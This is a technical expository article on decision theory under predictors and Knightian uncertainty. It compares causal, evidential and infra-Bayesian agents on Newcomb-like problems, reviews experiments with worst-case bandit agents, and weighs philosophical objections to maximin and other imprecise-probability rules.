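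Causal decision theory compares what each action would cause, and the agent's choice can no longer change what is in the boxes. If the opaque box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the theory recommends two-boxing whatever q is. Evidential decision theory instead uses probabilities conditional on the action. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.01 · $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing, so the theory recommends one-boxing.

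In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory does well against predictors in general. Evidential decision theory fails in the XOR blackmail problem, and both theories fail in counterfactual mugging. Kosoy judges them against the policy with the highest expected utility from the outset, assuming that the predictor predicts it correctly. Updateless decision theory recommends this policy, but Kosoy says it lacked a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

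### Learners that estimate the value of actions

Bell and colleagues study *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards may also depend on the agent's policy. Their learners are value-based, like many standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Such a learner estimates the future reward from each action in each state and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

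In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Since two-boxing earns 5 more for every p, the learner moves toward it until it always two-boxes and earns 5 per round. But the average reward of the whole policy is

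p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is to one-box always and earn 10. The learner's estimates can be perfectly accurate and still lead it to the worst policy. They measure what it would gain by changing one action while the predictor's expectations stay the same.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability maximizes expected reward, given how the environment responds to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a policy that is ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that its probability of choosing the action with the highest estimate goes to 1. If the learner converged to a policy that took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank a better action higher, and it would change its policy.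 In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

A learner that stops exploring might settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out what reward two-boxing gives. The theorem then requires only that the actions it continues to take are equally good. Even this weaker condition can exclude the best policy. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, but the agent also loses 100(p − ½)² whichever action it takes, where p is its probability of choosing a. The best policy is p = 0.505, but a value-based learner can't settle on it, because a always gives 1 more than b.

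If the environment responds continuously to the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it. In the problem "Death in Damascus", the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner takes the action it currently estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise. As ε goes to 0, its policy does not approach an even mixture, so it cannot converge.

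A softmax learner, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, does better on such problems. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if the learner's randomness decreased slowly enough. But they constructed another problem, with three actions, in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy chooses all three actions equally often, and learning pushes the agent away from that policy whenever it gets close.

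Sometimes the learner appears to keep switching between actions. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the learner, and it gets 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Wins and losses are equally likely, so its average reward is never above 0. It can get 0 by always playing rock, but then paper looks better because it would beat rock. Once it switches to paper, scissors looks better. In simulations, ε-greedy learners moved between the actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but have no proof.

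One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that do this converge to the best policy they consider. An infra-Bayesian agent also evaluates whole policies, because a law takes a policy as its input.

### Rewarding contradicted predictions

If an agent treats Omega's prediction as Knightian uncertainty and applies the maximin rule directly, its worst case for one-boxing is a wrong prediction, which Omega never makes. In the original problem, that worst case pays $0, because Omega might have expected two-boxing. Two-boxing pays at least $1,000, so the agent would two-box.

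Kosoy and Appel's construction excludes wrong predictions but still uses only ordinary environments:

1. For each deterministic policy ρ, write down how the world would behave if Omega had predicted ρ. Once ρ is fixed, this depends only on the history and the latest action, so it is an ordinary environment μ_ρ.
2. Change μ_ρ so that any action that contradicts ρ leads immediately to the highest possible reward. The sources call this outcome "Nirvana".
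3. Form a law from the set of all these environments, so that nature picks the predicted policy.
4. Choose the policy with the highest guarantee.

For Newcomb's problem, this gives:

| | Nature picks "one-box" | Nature picks "two-box" | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **one-box** | $1,000,000 | highest possible reward | $1,000,000 |
| **two-box** | highest possible reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nature chooses the prediction that minimizes the agent's reward, so it never chooses one that the agent would contradict. Each policy therefore earns the reward it would earn if the prediction were correct, so the agent one-boxes.

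The agent's belief that it would get a huge reward for contradicting the predictor is false, but Kosoy says on AXRP that it is consistent with everything the agent will observe, because the agent never contradicts a perfect predictor. The reward is set to the highest possible value only because the agent assumes the worst case. An agent that assumed the best case would need the lowest possible reward for contradictions instead.

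The reward for contradicting a prediction must be large enough that nature avoids wrong predictions. Suppose a wrong prediction lowers the agent's utility from 0.6 to 0.1, but the agent has only a 0.01 probability of contradicting it. Giving the agent a utility of 1 when it does so raises its expected utility to just 0.109, so nature would still choose the wrong prediction. Infinite reward solves this, since any positive probability of a contradiction makes the expected utility infinite. But it works only with deterministic policies, because an agent that could toss a private coin between one-boxing and two-boxing would contradict every prediction half the time and so expect infinite reward. Any coin the agent uses must therefore be modeled as part of the environment.

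Kosoy first considered the infinite reward ad hoc but later found a more natural interpretation, in which the set of possible next states is empty if the agent contradicts the prediction. The lowest value over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the maximin rule produces the infinite reward automatically.

### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

A version from 2025 represents contradictions by missing probability. A *contribution* θ assigns each outcome a nonnegative number, and the numbers add up to at most 1. The shortfall from 1 is the probability of a contradiction. A *supracontribution* is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution and, for each member, every contribution that is nowhere larger. This version uses losses between 0 and 1, and the expected loss under a supracontribution Θ is

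max over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) L(x).

Missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so a contradiction counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result, whereas in AIXI missing probability counted as the worst possible future. In terms of rewards, a contribution is an a-measure whose offset equals the missing probability.

The agent faces a partially observed decision process with these contributions in place of ordinary probabilities. Each state consists of a predicted policy, which the agent cannot see, and the observations so far in the current episode. At the start of each episode, nature may pick any predicted policy. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the next observation has the probabilities that the original problem specifies for that policy. If not, all the probability disappears and the process stops. The process is useful as a definition, but it has at least one state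 for every deterministic policy, so it quickly becomes too large to compute with.

### Blackmail and a coin toss

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

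An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, so the expected cost is 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = $10,990. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only if there are termites, and the expected cost is $10,000. So refusing is the better policy, and causal decision theory recommends it. But once the letter arrives, an evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites.

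In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. But after heads, both causal and evidential agents refuse, because paying now only loses them $100.

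The table gives the expected shortfall, in dollars, from the best outcome in each problem. The best outcome is $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem, no cost in XOR blackmail, and $10,000 in counterfactual mugging. A contradiction counts as a shortfall of 0.

| Problem and policy | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, one-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newcomb, two-box | 999,000 | 0 | 999,000 |
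| XOR blackmail, pay | 10,990 | 0 | 10,990 |
| XOR blackmail, refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mugging, pay | 5,050 | 5,000 | 5,050 |
| Mugging, refuse | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The wrong predictions show how missing probability works. Suppose the homeowner refuses to pay but nature has predicted payment. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and the letter arrives, but the owner's refusal contradicts the prediction, so this branch adds nothing to the expected loss. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter, which adds $10,000. Nature can't raise the expected loss by predicting wrongly, either here or in any other row. The agent therefore one-boxes, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger, which is the best policy in each problem.

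### When both boxes are transparent

The construction can fail if Omega's prediction concerns a situation that never occurs. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box if it saw it full. The best policies take only the second box when it is full and earn $1,000,000.

But nature can predict that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box. The box is then empty, so the agent never gets to contradict the prediction. It gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes and nothing otherwise. No policy can guarantee more than $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes when it sees an empty one but has no reason to prefer one-boxing when it sees a full one. If it would two-box on seeing a full box, the real Omega leaves the box empty every time, and the agent gets $1,000 per episode with no regret against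 its law.

The problem disappears if Omega leaves the box empty only when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it *empty*. An agent that would one-box in that case can't see an empty box without contradicting the prediction, so nature has to fill the box. The agent's best policy is then to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full, which earns it $1,001,000.

These cases differ in whether they satisfy *pseudocausality*, which roughly means that what happens to the agent does not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability 0. Formally, there must be a best policy π\* such that any other policy π is equally good if, when correctly predicted, π leads only to histories in which every action is one that π\* would also take. Otherwise, nature could predict π when the agent follows π\*, and the agent's actions would never contradict the prediction.

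In the failing example, π\* can be "two-box if empty, one-box if full" and π can be "always two-box". When Omega correctly predicts π, the agent always sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as π\* would, but earns only $1,000. The other best policy, "always one-box", fails the test in the same way. An agent following "one-box if empty, two-box if full" always sees an empty box and takes only that box, as "always one-box" would, but earns nothing.

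If a problem is pseudocausal and the agent faces it repeatedly, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in the decision process converges to the lowest loss in the original problem as the agent becomes more patient. Policies that are optimal for the process in this limit are also optimal for the original problem. An agent that learns a class of laws containing this process will therefore have a loss close to the best policy's, even if it doesn't know in advance that it faces a predictor of this kind.

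On AXRP, Kosoy suggests that pseudocausality may be a reasonable standard of fairness, since one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. But the transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't look especially contrived. A bank that lends only to people it expects will repay creates much the same situation, because someone who is refused a loan can't prove the bank wrong.

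Noise can make the problem pseudocausal. Suppose Omega fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. If nature makes this prediction about an agent that would one-box, then in each episode the agent has probability ε of seeing a full box and contradicting the prediction. With ε = 0.01, the probability that nature can make the wrong prediction in every episode without a contradiction is 0.37 over 100 episodes and 0.00004 over 1,000.

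A contradiction also cancels the losses from earlier episodes, so nature must limit its wrong predictions. The expected loss from k wrong predictions is at most about k · 0.99ᵏ episodes' worth of reward, which peaks at about 37 when k is near 100. Over 10,000 episodes, that is less than half a percent of the total. One-boxing and two-boxing on a full box have the same guarantee in a single episode, but one-boxing is better with two or more.

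The agent can also create the noise itself by sometimes taking an action it didn't intend. Omega then predicts the intended action and fills the box according to the action actually taken, so even an agent that intends to two-box sometimes sees a full box. Another solution gives impossible situations infinitesimal probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy considers both solutions a little hacky, although learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway.

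### An experiment with an imperfect predictor

The program described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also plays Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
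| **one-box** | 10 | 0 |
| **two-box** | 11 | 1 |

The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. An agent that always one-boxes finds the $10 with probability α and earns 10α on average. An agent that always two-boxes finds it with probability 1 − α and earns 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α on average. The two policies earn the same on average when 10α = 11 − 10α, which gives α = 0.55.

Randomising doesn't help here. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, and the average reward is

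11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The expected reward is linear in p, so the best choice is p = 1 when α is above 0.55 and p = 0 when it is below. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward. With α = 0.9, for example, one-boxing earns 9 per episode and two-boxing earns 2.

The agent learned nothing in this experiment, because its programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its beliefs could also depend directly on its policy, so it didn't need the device of rewarding contradicted predictions. It only had to evaluate the formula for a list of values of p and pick the best one. The experiment confirms the program does this correctly but doesn't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can discover from experience that it faces a predictor.

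The paper acknowledges that an evidential agent would also one-box, but argues that only the infra-Bayesian agent does so "for the correct reason". It says the evidential agent misunderstands the causal structure and can go wrong in similar problems. The experiment can't support this claim, because an evidential agent would compare the same two numbers, 10α and 11 − 10α, and switch to one-boxing at the same predictor accuracy. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't work out any causal structure either, since it received the predictor's formula.

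XOR blackmail provides better evidence because the two agents act differently in it. But an evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter could arrive would also refuse to pay, because its expected loss would be $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. The advantage comes from choosing a whole policy in advance, which an agent can do with a single probability distribution. Infra-Bayesianism does add an update rule under which the agent still prefers that policy after the letter arrives.

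## What does planning for the worst case gain and cost?

The maximin rule protects an agent from the worst environment in its set, but the agent gives up reward whenever the real environment is more favorable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* measures both effects in two bandit problems, using the program that also played Newcomb's problem. As a check, the program first played four ordinary bandits with a single distribution as its belief, and its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

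### An interval for each arm

In the first problem, an unknown mechanism sets new odds before every pull. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The maximin agent always pulls arm 2, because it guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per pull, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

Regret here is the difference between the better arm's probability of reward and that of the arm pulled. The maximin agent's regret is greatest when arm 1 has its highest probability and arm 2 its lowest, which gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per pull. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per pull.

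The classical agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme of the range, and an agent certain that the values are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it pulls arm 2, as the maximin agent does. The paper acknowledges this. The experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can reduce reward, but an ordinary uniform prior does as well as the maximin rule.

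The maximin choice does not minimise the largest regret either. An agent that pulls arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise has an expected regret of at most 0.1875 per pull.

The maximin agent ignores its results even if arm 1 keeps paying more. The paper defends this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then make it pay less often. But the algorithms for adversarial bandits mentioned earlier allow for such an adversary, and over 10,000 pulls of two arms they still earn within about 140 coins of the best single arm. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 throughout and arm 2 with probability 0.4, such an algorithm earns about 6,860 coins and the maximin agent earns 4,000. At worst, the algorithm earns about 3,860. An infra-Bayesian agent could do something similar if it also had a law under which arm 1 always pays well, but the agent in the experiment had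 no such law.

### A trap

In the second problem, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm has a small chance of a reward of −1000. The other arm never carries this risk.

The Bayesian agents give a risky world some prior probability. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky but, like the other agents, uses an even prior over which arm gives more reward. Regret is now the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true world. The greedy agents pick whichever arm currently looks best.

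| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm lowers the expected reward by 9.6. The median infra-Bayesian run in the risky setting contains one such pull.

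The Bayesian with the correct prior does equally well, because averaging over that prior already favours caution. A prior far below 99 percent would be enough. If q is the probability of a risky world, the arm that gives a reward more often has an expected value of 0.7 − 10q, which drops below 0.3 once q exceeds 4 percent. A Bayesian that started with even odds would therefore avoid the trap too.

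The Bayesian agent that fails assigns a probability of 1 percent to a risky world when 99 percent of worlds are risky. It keeps pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe shows that the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 percent, close to the rate in the table. Thompson sampling with the same prior does little better, with a median regret of 595.2.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives more reward and then avoids it, because that arm might be a trap. Each time it does so, it gives up 0.4 in reward, and it does so 99 times in the median run. Its average regret is lower than that of an agent that pulls the higher-reward arm until a disaster occurs only if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky.

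The infra-Bayesian agent avoids a large loss without needing a good estimate of the risk, but gives up a moderate amount of reward if the risk turns out to be rare. Its designers still have to anticipate the trap. If they had left risky worlds out of the set, the agent would have pulled the trapped arm just as readily as the misinformed Bayesian.

### Larger problems

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have tried related methods on far larger problems, usually by approximating the maximin rule. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms under 273 settings of disturbances such as noisy observations, altered physics and delays, on tasks that included controlling humanoid robots. On average, the robust algorithms did better than standard ones, but both kinds got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did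 not reliably predict where it did well.

We can't credit the whole advantage to worst-case planning, because some of the algorithms train in environments with randomly varied physics, which is closer to averaging.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) isolates the effect better by varying the size of the set of transition probabilities. In the undisturbed environment, agents trained without robustness averaged a return of 0.366, while robustly trained agents averaged about 0.33 to 0.35, or 4 to 10 percent less. Under a large change in the transitions, every robust version did better than the ordinary one. Enlarging the set beyond a moderate size made little difference.

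Worst-case planning can also help an agent that learns from recorded data and cannot experiment. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that had the best average score of those compared on D4RL, a standard collection of such data. This is probably because an agent with little data tends to overrate actions it has rarely seen, and a worst-case estimate counteracts that. Part of the gain may also come from the method's limit on how fast the policy changes.

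How well planning for the worst case works depends largely on the shape of the set. According to *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), early sets with simple bounds were a poor match for actual model errors, and sets defined by statistical distance from an estimated model fit them better.

### Why the worst case rather than the best?

Kosoy defends the maximin rule with the result from the section on learning. If the true environment satisfies a law in a learnable class, a patient agent earns at least about as much as that law guarantees.

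Planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and an adversary sets the probability for another lever anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 before each pull. An agent that plans for the best case chooses the second lever and may average 0.1 per pull forever. It cannot learn to switch by rejecting the assumed range, because a probability of 0.1 is consistent with that range.

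On this view, an agent can use the maximin rule without believing that the world is hostile. It uses the lowest value because that is all that a law guarantees. The agent may still be optimistic about which law is true. For example, Kosoy's bandit algorithm first tries the law with the highest guaranteed value.

Worst-case planning is useful only if the laws guarantee enough reward, since a guarantee of 0.1 is of little use to an agent that could easily have earned 0.8.

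### Sets that are too wide

A common objection is that an agent that admits how little it knows must consider a wide set of environments, and that a wide set makes every option look terrible. If some environment in the set ends in disaster whatever the agent does, all policies have the same worst-case guarantee. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

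One reply is that completely uninformative sets of priors are a special case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley considers such sets trivial models of little practical use, but thinks that only slightly narrower sets can lead to reasonable conclusions. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent's prior probability that it is 0.7 ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the posterior probability ranges from 0.90 to nearly 1. If the prior range had included 0 and 1, the posterior range would still run from 0 to 1.

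Infra-Bayesianism has another remedy, the prior over laws described earlier, under which a law that allows anything has no effect on the choice.

Neither reply helps a designer decide how wide to make the set. In the trap bandit, the agent earned about 39 fewer coins per run when the set included the risky worlds and those worlds were rare. No theorem could have settled whether that loss was worth accepting.

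### Sets that are as arbitrary as priors

If no evidence singles out 0.45 as the probability of an event, an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 may be no easier to justify. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the exact boundaries are arbitrary, but argues that a set is still less arbitrary than a single number because it reflects the agent's lack of sufficient reason to commit to one guess. The essay also rejects weighting the distributions in the set and averaging them, since the weights would usually be just as hard to justify.

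The exact boundaries of the intervals matter to the extent that they affect the agent's decision. In the first bandit problem, the agent pulls arm 2 as long as arm 2's lower end is above arm 1's, whatever the upper ends are. But if the lower ends were 0.40 and 0.41, a small change to either could reverse the choice, just as a small change in a prior can.

Sometimes the boundaries of the set of models have a statistical basis, as when a robust MDP uses confidence intervals. But there may be no data about a possibility like the trap, so statistics can't justify including it or leaving it out.

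### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise beliefs. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability between 10 and 80 percent. Somebody offers it two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

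The agent knows about both offers beforehand and learns nothing about the weather between them. Accepting both bets gains $5 for certain, so rejecting both is a mistake whatever the agent believes about rain. A precise agent never makes this mistake, because it finds A attractive if its probability of rain is below 60 percent and B attractive if it is above 40 percent, so it always finds at least one of them attractive.

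For the imprecise agent, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If a rule permits any choice that at least one of the agent's distributions supports, the agent may reject A and then reject B. Elga also considers a stricter rule, under which the agent bets as if its probability were the midpoint, 45 percent. The agent would then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that supposedly supports no precise probability.

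Elga originally believed that the maximin rule also allows an agent to reject both bets, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maximin agent that thinks ahead works backwards from the second offer. If it has accepted A, adding B raises its worst case from −$5 to $5, so it will accept B. If it has rejected A, taking B alone has a worst case of −$7.50, so it will reject B and end up with $0. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 rather than $0, so the agent accepts both bets.

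If a maximin agent doesn't know that bet B is coming, it rejects bet A because A's worst case is negative, and then rejects B for the same reason. A precise agent accepts at least one of them even without warning. This is an advantage of precise beliefs, although a smaller one than Elga first claimed.

Other philosophers dispute the premise. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of choices. Years earlier, Levi had accepted that an agent may reject both bets, because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sets of distributions could still be a good model of *belief* even without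 good decision rules, since choosing between any two goods that are hard to compare raises similar problems.

### Avoiding information and honouring sunk costs

Another drawback, which Elga mentions in his correction and credits to Teddy Seidenfeld, is that a maximin agent will sometimes pay to avoid information. The agent with the painted coin in the section on updating is one example.

That agent conditions every distribution on what it sees and then chooses again. An agent that keeps to its original policy avoids this problem. It can still follow any policy that was available without the information, so free information can never lower its best guarantee. The infra-Bayesian update also avoids the problem, by keeping the value of the branches that did not occur.

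But this solution invites a different criticism. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008, published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an ambiguity-averse agent that keeps to its plans may let irrelevant past costs influence its decisions. Ellsberg's urn gives an example with the same structure as theirs. Before the draw, the agent can pay a fee that raises its payment on a yellow ball from 0 to 1. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or on black. The agent can't recover the fee, and the payment on yellow no longer matters, yet an agent that keeps to its best plan bets on black if it paid the fee and on red if it did not.

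Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing the analysis explained. They doubt that Ellsberg's choices pass this test once people see their consequences over time. They also object that the updated belief here depends on what the agent stood to gain, when beliefs should change only in response to facts.

A defender of worst-case planning can answer that the plan has the higher guarantee before the draw, but must still accept that two agents with the same evidence and the same options may rationally bet on different colours. An agent with precise probabilities can always both keep its plan and ignore the past, and this seems to be the strongest argument for Al-Najjar and Weinstein's position.

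They concede that ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. An agent that deals with predictors and competitors will often be in that situation.

### Other rules for the same beliefs

An agent can have a credal set and still reject the maximin rule. Suppose a stallholder believes that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8 and must choose one of five uses for the stall. The first two columns give the profit in each kind of weather, and the next two give the lowest and highest expected profit over the credal set. An option's largest regret is the most that its expected profit can fall below the best option's at any one probability in the range.

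| Option | Rain | Dry | Lowest | Highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sell umbrellas | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| sell ice cream | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| sell raincoats | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| let the stall directly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| let it through an agency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The maximin rule recommends letting the stall directly. The other rules give different answers:

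- *E-admissibility*, which is part of Levi's theory, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Umbrellas are best if the probability of rain is above 4/9 and ice cream is best if it is below, so it permits these two.
- *Maximality* rules out an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. It rules out the agency, because letting directly always pays more, and permits the other four.
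- *Hurwicz's rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by α times the lowest value plus 1 − α times the highest. It recommends umbrellas for α below about 0.78, raincoats up to about 0.92, and letting the stall for anything higher.
- *Minimax regret* recommends raincoats.

Maximin and minimax regret both pick options here that would not maximise expected profit under any single probability of rain. Allowing randomised choices removes much of this oddity. A lottery with a 70 percent chance of selling umbrellas and a 30 percent chance of selling ice cream has a higher expected profit than selling raincoats or letting the stall, whatever the probability of rain. Maximality would therefore rule out both options if such lotteries were available.

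Under minimax regret, an agent's choice can depend on options it rejects. If the stallholder's freezer breaks and they can no longer sell ice cream, the largest regret of selling umbrellas falls to 1 and that of selling raincoats falls to 2.8. The stallholder then switches from raincoats to umbrellas, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Under maximin, removing a rejected option never changes the choice, but the rule ignores how much better another option might have done.

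Hurwicz's rule with α = 1 is the maximin rule, and lower values make it less pessimistic. An agent that uses a lower value needs a reason for its choice of α and loses the guarantee that Kosoy's defence relies on. With α = 0.5, the stallholder sells umbrellas and may expect as little as 2.

E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options, so a program that uses them needs another rule to pick one. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that maximality gives almost no guidance to people who care about the very long run, because nearly any choice between charities is supported by some reasonable distribution. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that maximality still works well for modest goals. For example, no sensible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to stay on the pavement. The essay attributes the problem to the scale of the goal, and says people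 can use other moral considerations to choose among the remaining options.

A small improvement to one option may not settle such a choice. If the rent for the stall rose from 3 to 3.1, maximality would still permit all four options. By contrast, an agent that was exactly indifferent between two of them would choose whichever one improved.

### An agent that plans for the best case

Two papers that Marcus Hutter co-wrote apply opposite attitudes to a general reinforcement learner. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe an optimist, which chooses a policy by

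max over π of max over μ of V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment μ. The optimist repeats the calculation as it learns.

They derive this rule from axioms about bets. Under the strict version of the axioms, an agent finds a bet acceptable exactly when it finds the opposite bet rejectable, and such an agent has a single probability distribution. The weaker version only requires an agent that finds a bet rejectable to find the opposite bet acceptable, so it may find both acceptable. The agent then has a set of distributions and finds a bet acceptable if it looks good under at least one of them. Reversing the roles of acceptance and rejection gives a pessimist.

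The optimist takes both of Elga's bets without thinking ahead. It would pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and up to $90 for one that pays $100 if it stays dry. If it bought both at those prices, it would lose $70 whatever the weather. Sunehag and Hutter answer that their agent doesn't accept several bets at once, and that it may have to accept a bet to learn anything from it.

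One example has six places in a row. The agent starts at the first, where the reward is 0 per round. The next four give −1 per round, and the last gives 1 per round in the good world or −1 in the bad world. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking to the end returns about 3.1 in the good world, while walking there and back returns about −6.1 in the bad world. A precise agent that gives the two worlds even odds stays at the first place and never learns which world it is in. The optimistic agent walks to the end and comes back if the reward there is −1.

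Sunehag and Hutter prove the clearest results for a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment in which it could get the most reward, follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it, and then removes it from the list. After some finite time, the agent does as well as possible from the history it has reached. This holds even if the environment it currently assumes is not the true one, because the agent receives exactly the reward it predicted, and that prediction was at least as high as the most it could get in the true environment.

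Before that, the agent can fall short by more than a fraction δ of the maximum total reward only in rounds shortly before a contradiction. With m environments, there are at most

(m − 1) · ln(1/δ) / (1 − γ)

such rounds. For ten environments, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is about 4,100 rounds.

The bound is useless for a list of a million environments, but the agent can sometimes discard many of them at once. Suppose each observation has 20 features, each fixed at 0 or 1, which allows about a million environments. The agent can build all of them from 40 partial rules, such as "feature 7 is always 1". Every contradiction then eliminates at least one rule, and the factor m − 1 falls from about a million to 20.

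Sunehag and Hutter also cover an agent with several priors, such as versions of AIXI based on different programming languages. The agent becomes nearly optimal from the history it has reached if every prior gives the true environment some weight and, after some point, the expected value under at least one prior is always at least as high as the best value achievable in the true environment. With only one prior, the expected value under that prior would always have to be that high.

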